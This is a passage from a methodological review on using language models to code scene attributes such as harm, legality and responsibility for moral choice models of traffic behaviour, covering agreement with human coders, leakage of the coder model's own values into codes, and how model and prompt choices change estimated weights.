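People and models tended to have trouble with the same texts. The researchers set aside one person's code and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the person set aside 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. In the second case, the person set aside is always in the majority, so the models matched the human majority about two-thirds of the time. The models also disagreed more among themselves on texts that people disagreed about. Five subject experts coded 20 texts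 each from two of the studies, and agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed but only 60% where the models were most divided.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that coding quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive people over recent models. The expert check supports the first conclusion. The second relies on a fairly low standard for human coding, since the coders had no training or practice round, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. A model that matches people's rate of agreement can still make harmful errors, since errors that people share can follow a pattern.

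A clearer codebook greatly improved agreement in the one study where researchers tried it. The task was to decide whether government documents discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and a rule for mixed cases raised alpha among the three human coders from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had seen the texts before, which may have helped. Alpha for several models, which had no memory of the first round, also rose to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions.

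### When no single code is right

Some situations stay ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving those codes undecided and reporting the range of possible results. If 30 of 100 manoeuvres are clearly illegal, 60 clearly legal and 10 arguable, then between 30% and 40% are illegal.

A person has to decide which cases are arguable, which is impractical for thousands of them. The proposal therefore uses disagreement among several models as a stand-in and corrects it with a random sample that people check:

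Ã = Â + (S/π)(A − Â)

Here Â is 1 if the models' disagreement marks a scene as arguable, A is the person's judgment, S is 1 if a person checked the scene, and π is the probability of being checked. Suppose the models mark 15% of all scenes as arguable. In the checked sample, they mark 16% and people mark 12%. The models' rate in the sample is 4 points too high, so we subtract 4 points from 15% and estimate that 11% of all scenes are arguable.

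The researchers tried this on a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. They judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. Allowing either code for such passages was enough to reverse the sign of an estimated coefficient. An ordinary regression on the models' codes looked much more precise only because it assumed that every passage had one right code.

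The coded variable was the outcome in that study, but in a choice model it is an attribute, and the same idea then gives wide ranges. Suppose crossing is clearly dangerous in 150 scenes, clearly safe in 750 and arguable in 100. People cross in 50 of the dangerous scenes, 450 of the safe ones and 50 of the arguable ones. Coding every arguable scene as dangerous gives a logit weight of −0.81 on danger, and coding them all as safe gives −1.05. Mixed codings can give anything from −0.25 to −1.61. The extremes occur only if the codes for the arguable scenes correlate perfectly with people's choices, which is unlikely if the coder never saw those choices. Still, trying only the two uniform codings would understate the uncertainty.

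### Do models follow the codebook or the everyday meaning?

A model can agree with human coders without applying the written definitions. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that one protest dataset counts rallies in support of a cause as protests and another excludes them. A model that uses the everyday meaning of "protest" will get most codes right under either definition, but will miscode the cases where the researchers' definition differs from the everyday one.

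Their tests on small open models suggest that this happens. In one, they added a rule that a category doesn't apply to documents mentioning elephants, then added mentions of elephants to some documents, and the models did poorly. In another case, a model coded a passage supporting education spending as pro-welfare, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions among the category names. On protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original meaning of the names 56% of the time. Further training on human-coded examples made two small models keep to the original meanings more often in all six tests, but follow the definitions reliably more often in only one. A model can therefore become more accurate without getting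 better at following instructions.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, found that reversing the order of a codebook's entries changed 21% of the codes that four small models assigned, while accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%. Two codings with similar accuracy can thus differ on a fifth of the cases, and could give quite different weights in a choice model.

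Swapped definitions are an artificial test, and people might struggle with them too. The models in these three tests were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Nakamura and colleagues gave newer models a codebook on political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith had used. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the dataset's original codes at alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three researchers. Large recent models probably apply specialised codebooks much better, but agreement alone doesn't show that they would follow an unusual definition.

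A moral choice study can use a few invented scenes to test whether a model follows the study's coding rules. For example, if harm is scored 1 only when it is more likely than not, a model that scores a 30% chance of a minor injury as 1 is probably applying a different definition of harm.

### Same verdict, different grounds

Evidence on moral content suggests that agreement between models and people about verdicts is a poor guide to their agreement about attributes. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and seven models judge 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. For some kinds of case, the coders also ticked the principles behind their verdict, such as harm, respect or promise-keeping.

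The researchers measured the overlap between two coders as the number of principles both ticked divided by the number either ticked. If one coder ticks harm and respect and the other ticks harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is 1/3. For everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For excuses for not doing a duty, the averages were 0.265 and 0.235.

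Those gaps are small, and the human–model figures include weaker open models, but the differences follow a pattern. In one case, someone who should pay at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), and the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%). The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did, although it was the principle people cited most for these cases.

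A model coding responsibility could make a similar mistake by rating the cyclist as more responsible for the swerve because they had run a red light a minute earlier, even though the van door caused the swerve. The next section discusses the causes of such errors, including any pull towards socially desirable answers. The human comparison here is also narrow, because it uses five annotators with broadly similar Central European backgrounds.

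### What human coders can certify

Human codes also contain error. If two equally reliable people score harm with independent errors, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of each. Suppose that correlation is 0.64, and the model's scores correlate at 0.72 with each person's. The correlation between two sets of scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so the model's reliability is 0.72²/0.64 = 0.81. The model would then be more reliable than either person. The calculation is invalid if the coders make the same mistakes, for instance if they all overlook the taxi.

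Shared mistakes are a real risk with moral content. In *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), two annotators judged whether German texts used moral values to press a demand. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled the cases where they differed. Three experts then reread the test-set texts labelled as not moralizing and found 278 that were. They didn't reread the texts labelled as moralizing in the same way, so there is no matching count of false positives. How well a model compares with human coders also depends on who those coders are. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, the model did better than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher.

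Some disagreement comes from differences between coders rather than from slips or a flawed codebook. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used tweets that 23 trained annotators had coded for moral values. A classifier that predicted the same code for every annotator had an F1 score, averaged over the classes, of 62.6 out of 100 against individual annotators' codes. Letting it learn each annotator's tendencies raised the score to 72.8. Adding coders averages out their slips, but if coders have lasting tendencies, the average still depends on which coders are chosen.

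A traffic lawyer's judgment of legality should probably count for more than a passer-by's, but nobody has that kind of authority on whether the cyclist was responsible for the danger. Drivers may blame the cyclist for swerving, and cyclists may blame whoever opened the van door. A model meant to explain choices should use the views of the people who made them. For a goal function that will control vehicles on public roads, the choice of panel is partly a political decision, and a majority vote among coders would hide it. It's better to keep every coder's answer and estimate the weights separately for each group's codes. If the weights hardly change, the disagreement doesn't matter for that purpose.

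### A validation plan for a moral choice study

Suppose a team has 10,000 dashcam clips, each with two possible manoeuvres, and wants to check a model's codes. It should first settle the codebook on clips it won't use again. The validation in *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's reactions to distant policy risks, is a good template. Two raters drafted the codebook and calibrated it over three rounds, using 60 responses kept out of the final test. They then independently coded 200 new responses without seeing the model's labels. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) adds that people and the model must have the same complete codebook. If people work from a definition in their heads, their codes are a poor test of the written one.

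The team then draws clips at random and has people code both manoeuvres in each. Rare attributes need extra clips. If 5% of 400 manoeuvres are illegal, there are only 20 to check, and a coder that misses 4 of them has an estimated false negative rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 42%. The team can add clips that the model flagged as illegal, provided it knows each clip's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. The randomly drawn clips show how well the model codes ordinary material. In *The As-If Machine*, half of the 200 responses were drawn at random. On these, the model's kappas with the two raters were 0.71 and 0.66, and both 95% intervals had a lower bound of 0.39.

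At least three people should code every clip, without seeing the model's codes, each other's codes or what participants chose. Some projects save effort by showing people the model's codes. For example, Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, showed annotators a model's label and explanation and asked whether it was correct. This may be a good way to produce codes, but it's a poor test of the model, because a plausible explanation can persuade annotators to accept a wrong label. The human-coded clips should also stay out of the prompts and any training data, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises.

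The team should report agreement and error rates separately for each attribute, because the average can be good even when the codes for responsibility are useless, if the other five attributes are easy to code. It should then tabulate how the errors in each attribute vary with the other attributes and with the choices. This table uses invented numbers to show the average error in the model's harm codes, in steps of the harm scale.

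| Manoeuvre | Most people chose it | Most people rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Illegal | 0.31 | 0.52 |

The model overrates harm in illegal manoeuvres, which would distort the weight on law-breaking. The gap between the columns may indicate differential error. It could also arise because people reject harmful manoeuvres more often and the model exaggerates serious harm. To distinguish between these explanations, the team can regress the error on all the human-coded attributes and the share of people who chose the manoeuvre. If that share still predicts the error, the weight on harm is suspect.

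Random errors in the human codes can create false patterns in such a table. A coder's high harm scores will include some that are too high by accident, so the model will seem to underrate harm wherever that coder's scores are high. The team can avoid this by using one person's codes to sort the manoeuvres and another's to measure the model's error, as long as the two people's mistakes are independent. The same human-coded subsample can later help to adjust the weights, so the team should keep every individual code and each clip's chance of selection.

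## Can the coder model's own values enter the attributes?

Suppose a coder model gives crossing the line a higher harm score when the line is solid than when it is dashed, although the road is equally clear in both cases. The higher score probably comes from the model's judgement that breaking the rule is wrong. This is value leakage, in which the coder model's own evaluation of a situation enters attribute values that should only describe it. It is a systematic error that is hard to catch, because the codes look sensible and the choice model fits the data as well as it would without the leakage, or better.

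Below, a coder's verdict means the answer it would give if asked how wrong a manoeuvre is overall. Most of the evidence on how verdicts affect codes comes from essay marking, political texts and image classification, not from moral choice.

### How a verdict gets into a description

A teacher who likes an essay's argument may also give it a higher mark for grammar. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and language models show it too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on five skills. After accounting for essay quality, the correlation among a model's five scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained people also show the effect, and on two sets of English essays that people had marked trait by trait, no model showed more of it than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. Sunkavalli considers the comparison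 unresolved because the measure depends heavily on how it is calculated. In a traffic study, the same effect would raise the scores for harm, distress and illegality together whenever a manoeuvre seemed bad overall.

An irrelevant detail can produce a halo effect in a model's codes. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers told a language model that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed a business model. The famous names shifted its codes by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) reports that three vision-language models judged attractive people more favourably on traits such as trustworthiness in 28, 32 and 33 of 33 scenarios. A model that uses a photograph to code how responsible a cyclist was could also be influenced by the cyclist's attractiveness.

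The closest evidence on a moral attribute concerns intention. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes the classic case of the Knobe effect, in which a chief executive starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment and not caring either way. If the environment suffers, people say the executive harmed it intentionally. If it benefits, they say the help was unintentional, although the executive's attitude is identical. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) 40 scenarios with bad side effects and 40 with good ones, and asked for intention scores from 0 to 10. The pretrained versions scored the two kinds similarly, but the versions further trained to follow instructions all scored the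 bad side effects as more intentional. Researchers who want to record what ordinary viewers believed about someone's intentions should probably keep this asymmetry.

Coders also fill gaps in a description with their own assumptions, as Morlat and colleagues' model did when it coded a stranger walking towards a barn as an armed attacker. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Four models coded each statement as positive, neutral or negative, once without a party name and once with each of four parties attached. Naming the Greens made a positive code 14 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made it 16 points less likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only those two party names changed human coders' codes, whereas the models' codes also changed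 with the names of the two parties nearer the centre.

Using the party name may be reasonable, because many of the statements are vague and knowing who wrote one helps a reader interpret it. But it is a mistake if the codebook asks only what the words say. Similarly, a wrong guess about the taxi's speed is an ordinary coding error, but it becomes value leakage if the guess depends on the verdict, for example if the coder assumes that the taxi will stop because braking seems the proper thing to do.

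Some attributes are partly evaluative. Scoring how responsible the cyclist was for the swerve requires some view of what cyclists and drivers owe each other. Such an attribute has no value-free score for the coder's values to distort, so a researcher can only check the coder against the people whose judgement the score is meant to reflect. Physical harm is different, because people with opposite views about traffic law can still agree on whether anyone was hurt.

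### Labels that models avoid or overuse

Training that makes a model polite and careful may also affect how readily it uses labels such as "hateful", "reckless" or "at fault". Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for this effect by having three open 7-billion-parameter models code tweets for hate speech, offensive language, opinions on abortion and three less sensitive concepts, using four prompts. The table gives the hate-speech results with the plainest prompt. The last column, added here, uses the earlier formula for yes-or-no attributes in a linear regression, assuming that the errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

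| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged | Estimated share of hate speech (true share 43%) | Naive weight as a share of the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 44% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 47% |

Zephyr's estimate of how common hate speech is was exactly right, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. Out of 500 tweets, it missed about 68 hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 68 others. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed these errors. Mistral and Qwen instead flagged most of the harmless tweets. All three sets of codes would shrink a choice model's weight by more than half, even though Zephyr's total was correct.

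All three models missed a larger share of the offensive tweets than they wrongly flagged among the rest, but the size of the gap varied. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and flagged 3% of the rest, while the other two missed 26% to 31% and flagged 17% to 18%. All three also underestimated opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 points, finding it in only 28% to 44% of the tweets when 67.5% opposed it. They labeled many of the tweets they missed as having no stance.

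None of the four prompts fixed these problems for all the models. Asking for brief reasoning before the label reduced Zephyr's missed hate speech from 32% to 20% and raised Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 44% to 54%, but it lowered Qwen's estimate from 44% to 41%. Two other prompts, one stressing safety and fairness and one telling the model that it was a "deterministic text-classification function", moved Mistral's abortion estimate further from the truth.

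Kotte interprets the errors as social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that looks most acceptable, but other explanations also fit the results. The prompts named the labels without defining them, so Mistral may have applied a broad everyday meaning of "hate speech". A weak model may also miss opposition to abortion when a tweet only hints at it. The three models differ in both their original training data and their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, as Kotte acknowledges. The abortion result rests on 280 tweets about one topic, and much larger current models may behave differently.

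### A leak that the fit can't reveal

Suppose people's true weights are 1 for harm (X₁) and 0.5 for law-breaking (X₂), leaving out the minus signs. The coder records law-breaking correctly, but half of its verdict enters the harm code, and its verdict treats the two attributes as equally bad:

W₁ = X₁ + 0.5(X₁ + X₂) = 1.5X₁ + 0.5X₂

Solving for true harm gives X₁ = 0.67W₁ − 0.33X₂. What people care about can then be written in terms of the codes:

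X₁ + 0.5X₂ = 0.67W₁ + 0.17X₂

The estimated weights are therefore 0.67 and 0.17. Law-breaking loses most of its weight because the harm code already partly reflects whether a law was broken. The ratio of harm to law-breaking doubles from 2 to 4, so people seem much less concerned about the law than they are. If the true weight on law-breaking had been less than a third of the weight on harm, its estimated weight would have had the wrong sign.

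The fit doesn't change, because W₁ and X₂ together contain the same information as X₁ and X₂. The choice model therefore assigns the same probability to every choice, including choices held back for testing. But a vehicle that applies the estimated weights to accurately measured harm can make the wrong choice. Suppose braking would cause one more unit of harm than crossing, and crossing would involve three more units of law-breaking. With the true weights, the penalties are 1 for braking and 1.5 for crossing, so the vehicle brakes. With the estimated weights, they are 0.67 and 0.5, so it crosses.

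If the verdict affects the law-breaking code in the same way, the weights become 0.63 and 0.13, and the ratio rises to 5. If two attributes are unrelated in the scenes and equally variable, their codes would then correlate at 0.6. So if the model's codes correlate much more strongly than careful human codes of the same scenes, the verdict may be affecting them.

The size of the distortion depends on how the coder's values compare with people's. In the table, the leak into the harm code stays the same and only the verdict changes.

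| Coder's verdict | Harm weight | Law-breaking weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Only harm matters | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Same trade-off as people | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Harm and law-breaking matter equally | 0.67 | 0.17 | 4 |
| Only law-breaking matters | 1 | 0 | No weight on the law |

When the coder model makes the same trade-off as the people in the study, the leak of its verdicts into the attributes shrinks both weights by a third but doesn't change their ratio. So if verdicts leak, it matters a great deal whether models weigh moral considerations the way people do.

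### Do models value the same things as people?

Language models' moral judgments differ from people's in several respects. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, and rewrote the dilemmas in three ways. One version spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third turned a stranger into someone close. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the close relationship had the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule, and the consequences had the smallest, at 8 points. Most of the models, however, reacted most strongly to the consequences. A model that resembled people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react like people to the changes.

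Larger models have moral preferences closer to people's, but the gap narrows slowly with size. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave thousands of dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine to 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Takemoto estimated nine preferences for each configuration, such as sparing the young or those crossing legally, and measured their distance from the human averages. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were closer than their size alone would predict.

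Both studies measured what models choose when asked to choose. A model could have unusual preferences and still describe a scene accurately, so this is evidence about how harmful it would be if a model's preferences affected the attributes it codes, not about whether they do.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about a related worry, that models code texts the way majority groups do. It compared three models with thousands of human annotators who had rated texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. The annotators' sex, race and education made little difference to how often a model agreed with them, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to the next. Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor of how often a model agreed with them, partly because a model can't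 agree with everyone when people are split.

This is decent evidence against a simple demographic slant. It is much weaker evidence about values, since two people of the same sex, race and education can have opposite views about breaking traffic rules. The comparison would also not show an effect of the model's values if they shifted the codes away from every group equally.

### A leak that improves the fit

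Leakage can also bring in a factor that the choice model omits. Suppose people's ratings of how unacceptable various manoeuvres are depend on harm (X) and inconsiderateness (Z), each with a weight of 1. X and Z are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The researcher codes harm but not inconsiderateness. If the harm codes are accurate, a linear regression still gives harm a weight of 1, and the effect of Z becomes part of the unexplained variation.

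Now suppose the coder gives inconsiderate manoeuvres higher harm scores, so that W = X + 0.5Z. The estimated weight is the covariance of the codes with the ratings, divided by the variance of the codes:

(1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 1.2

The weight on harm is 20% too high, yet the model fits the ratings better. The variance it explains rises from 1 to 1.2² × 1.25 = 1.8. If the ratings have a total variance of 4, the share explained rises from 25% to 45%. A researcher who chose between two coders by how well their codes predict people's ratings would therefore pick the one whose values leak into its codes. The same happens in a logit, although leaving out Z also shrinks the weights there. If the attributes are differences between two options, the harm weight is roughly 0.9 with accurate codes and 1.2 with leaky ones.

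A stronger leak doesn't always inflate the weight more. If the coder adds all of Z to the harm score, the weight returns to its correct value of 1 and the fit improves again, but the label "harm" is now wrong because half the score's variance is inconsiderateness.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in concept bottleneck models. These neural networks first predict named concepts from an input, such as "black wings" from a photograph of a bird, and then predict the species from the concepts alone. A person should be able to see why the network gave its answer and correct any concept it got wrong. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as information about the final answer, or about other concepts, that the predicted concepts contain beyond what is in the true concepts. Its example is a network that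 recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so during training the network may encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation for no medical reason.

That closely resembles the second worked example, with the spread of the cancer in place of inconsiderateness. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from complete lists and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the last step was a simple weighted sum but the true relationship wasn't. An ethical goal function takes a weighted sum of a short list of attributes, so it resembles both cases where leakage rose.

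The analogy is limited because a concept bottleneck leaks when training rewards it for predicting the final answer, and a coder model that never sees people's choices gets no such reward. The coder model can therefore leak only if it already reacts to the same things as the people in the study. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage when they trained the concept part separately and rounded its output to yes or no, but this remedy doesn't carry over. A general-purpose coder model is already separate from the choice model, and its own verdict on a situation can still change a borderline attribute from no to yes.

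*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) studied networks whose concepts came from vision-language models, which is closer to the coding task. On photographs of celebrities, four such networks predicted the recorded gender almost perfectly from 39 other concepts, although they predicted the concepts themselves much less accurately than a network trained on human labels. Their leakage scores ran from 0.42 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.41 for that network. On photographs of birds, however, the networks that used vision-language models leaked almost nothing. These models were small, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the study still shows that a network can make good predictions even when its concepts are inaccurate.

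*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating all leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a network without leakage will then be inaccurate. It considers some leakage benign, provided the network still gives good answers when a person supplies the correct concepts. This is persuasive for a study that only forecasts choices, but the weights in a goal function need to match their labels because an engineer will apply them to measured harm. The leaky weight of 1.2 also fails the paper's test, since someone who enters the true harm gets an answer that is 20% too sensitive to it. Adding a column for inconsiderateness would be better than letting it affect the harm score.

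### Tests and remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask about one attribute at a time, but researchers have tested this only on essays. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score each skill in a separate query, the typical halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the main study. Some halo probably remains because every query still includes the whole essay, just as a query about harm would still include the solid line.

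A researcher can also hide information other than people's choices from the coder. For a judgement of responsibility, the clip should stop before anyone knows whether there was a crash. The Knobe effect is a good reason to expect this to help, but the evidence is indirect, because the experiment by Raimondi and colleagues varied whether the outcome was good or bad and had no condition that omitted it. The researcher could also remove the road markings from a written account of the scene before asking about harm. This would discard some evidence about harm, though, because road authorities tend to paint solid lines where overtaking is dangerous.

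Paired scenarios are the most direct way to detect a leak. The researcher changes one fact that should not affect an attribute and checks whether the attribute's code changes. The studies of party names, famous backers and side effects all used this method to look for leaks. For the cyclist scene, one version would have a solid line and the other a dashed line, and the text of both would state that the view ahead is clear. A second pair, differing only in a trivial detail such as the colour of the van, would show how much the codes vary for no reason, much as the unknown backer did in the business study.

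In the first worked example, changing only the legality would raise the harm code by 0.5, which is exactly the amount that leaks from law-breaking. Subtracting this amount would leave a code of 1.5X₁, because the code would still include the part of the verdict that depends on harm itself. The estimated weights would then be 0.67 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.33, so the correction would turn an overestimate of the ratio into an underestimate. Correcting the remaining error requires scenes whose true harm is known.

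Another check is to compare coders with different values. If two coders differ in how seriously they take traffic law and the estimated weights hardly change, leakage from legality is unlikely to be large. A simpler version is to instruct one model to code first as a strict traffic officer and then as a lenient one, though the instruction might also change how it reads the codebook. Agreement between coders is weaker evidence, because they may share a bias. Kotte's three models disagreed sharply about hate speech, which would have alerted a researcher, but they all understated opposition to abortion.

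Concept bottleneck research uses a different test. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each network after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels are unrelated to the pictures. A network that predicts only through its concepts should then do no better than chance, and any accuracy above that is leakage. Researchers who use a ready-made coder model can't retrain it this way, but as a rough substitute they can have it score an attribute that nobody should care about, such as the van's age. If that score still predicts people's choices after the human-coded attributes are in the choice model, it must reflect something other than the van's age.

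With an open model, researchers can intervene on the network itself. Raimondi and colleagues copied the internal activity of a single critical layer from the pretrained version into the instruction-trained one, and the Knobe effect disappeared. The result is encouraging for small models and one well-defined bias, but the method needs full access to both versions, which rules out most commercial models.

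Finally, a team with a human-coded subsample can regress the coding errors on the coder's verdict. The team would ask the coder, in a separate session, how wrong each manoeuvre is overall, and check whether harsher verdicts go with larger overestimates of harm. This test follows from the algebra above, but none of the leakage studies described here tried it on moral attributes. In the first worked example, the slope would be 0.5, but controlling for the human-coded attributes would hide the leak because the verdict consists entirely of harm and law-breaking. In the second example, those controls help by isolating the part of the verdict that comes from outside the choice model. The team should therefore run the regression with and without the controls.

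A positive slope doesn't prove that the verdict caused the error, because a coder that overestimates the traffic's speed will exaggerate the harm and therefore judge the manoeuvre more harshly. Running the solid-line and dashed-line pair on the scenes with the largest errors would help to distinguish these two explanations, since the speed is the same in both versions.

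## How much do the choice of model and prompt change the results?

Two researchers who code the same traffic scenes with different but equally sensible models and prompts may get different weights from the same choices. Several studies have measured how much results vary between setups (combinations of a model and a prompt). They come from political science, economics and education, and in most of them the coded variable is the outcome, not an attribute that explains a choice.

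### Thirteen million labels

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The test used 37 coding tasks, such as judging the ideology of a tweet, from 21 datasets that people had already coded. Eighteen models, from one with 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, coded the texts with five to seven prompts per task.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they fitted one logistic regression to the human codes and another to each setup's codes. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's codes showed a statistically significant difference that the human codes did not, failed to show one that the human codes did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

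| Coder | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error rate weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally. It fell by about 14 percentage points when model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 from 8 to 70 billion. Nearly all the improvement came from missing or reversing fewer real differences. The rate of false differences, which should be 5%, was 26% for both the smallest and largest Llama models.

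Errors were most common when the evidence was borderline. When the human codes fell just short of significance, the models' codes produced a false difference almost 70% of the time. Errors were less common for larger effects but still occurred. Error rates also varied widely by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing. More accurate codes led to fewer errors on average, but on one task a setup with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

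Counting conclusions this way is harsh, because two nearly identical estimates count as a disagreement if they fall on opposite sides of the significance cut-off. But the researchers had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. For a goal function, the size of an estimate matters more than its significance. Even when GPT-4o's codes led to the right significance and direction, the estimated difference was off by about 40% on average.

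Human codes reduced the errors most. Using 100 of them and no model codes brought false differences down to about 10%, and using 1,000 brought the overall error to about 20%. Choosing the model that did best on a human-coded sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, improved results by only about 4 points. Statistical corrections controlled false differences but missed many more real ones, a trade-off covered in the next section.

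### Honest error and picking the answer

Those rates apply to an honest researcher who picks one reasonable setup. Someone who wants a particular answer can try many setups and report the one that gives it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one setup that produced a false one. They could also hide 98% of the real differences and reverse 68%. Even when they used only the seven best models, they could produce a false difference in 70% of cases. For more than 96% of hypotheses, at least one setup gave the right answer, so readers have little basis for judging a result when a paper reports only one setup.

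A researcher can do this without meaning to. Choice modellers normally check that their weights have plausible signs. Someone who tries three prompts and keeps the one that gives harm a plausible negative weight has selected the setup by its result. Fixing the setup before estimating any weights prevents this, as does reporting every setup tried.

Prompts seem at first to matter very little. In the same study, the researchers could explain only 15% of the variation in errors, and the number of examples in a prompt and its level of detail accounted for under 1% of that explained portion. In the 14-study comparison described earlier, Nakamura and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding a definition of the topic each raised agreement with people by only about 0.006.

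But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that rewording a prompt can change the codes a lot even when the meaning stays the same. Rearranging the prompt's clauses gave results 8 to 28 percentage points away from those of the other wordings, though using synonyms made no clear difference. These findings are compatible because a particular wording can shift the result, in a direction nobody can predict, even though no style of prompt is much better on average.

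### When the coded variable is a regressor

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out how coding error biases a linear regression in two cases. Let V be the true value of the coded variable, V̂ the model's code and Δ = V̂ − V the coding error. If the coded variable is the outcome and W explains it, then

naive slope = true slope + λ(Δ|W)

where λ(Δ|W) is the slope from regressing the error on W. If the coded variable is a regressor, meaning that it explains W, then

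naive slope = λ(V|V̂) × true slope + λ(ν|V̂)

Here λ(V|V̂) is the slope from regressing the true values on the codes, and ν is everything else that affects W.

Suppose a coder's harm scores contain only classical error. A researcher who asks whether manoeuvres are more harmful at night uses harm as the outcome. The error is unrelated to the time of day, so λ(Δ|W) is zero and the estimate is right on average. A researcher who asks how harm affects people's ratings uses the same scores as a regressor. Now λ(V|V̂) is the reliability of the scores, which is below 1, so the slope shrinks. (Yes-or-no codes are less forgiving, because random mistakes in them bias the outcome case too.)

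With several attributes, λ(V|V̂) is a table of slopes, which also produces the spillover between attributes described earlier. The term λ(ν|V̂) is the effect of differential error.

In a choice model, the choice is the outcome, and attributes such as harm and legality are always regressors. The 31% error rate for GPT-4o comes from tests in which the coded variable was the outcome, so it can't be applied to moral weights.

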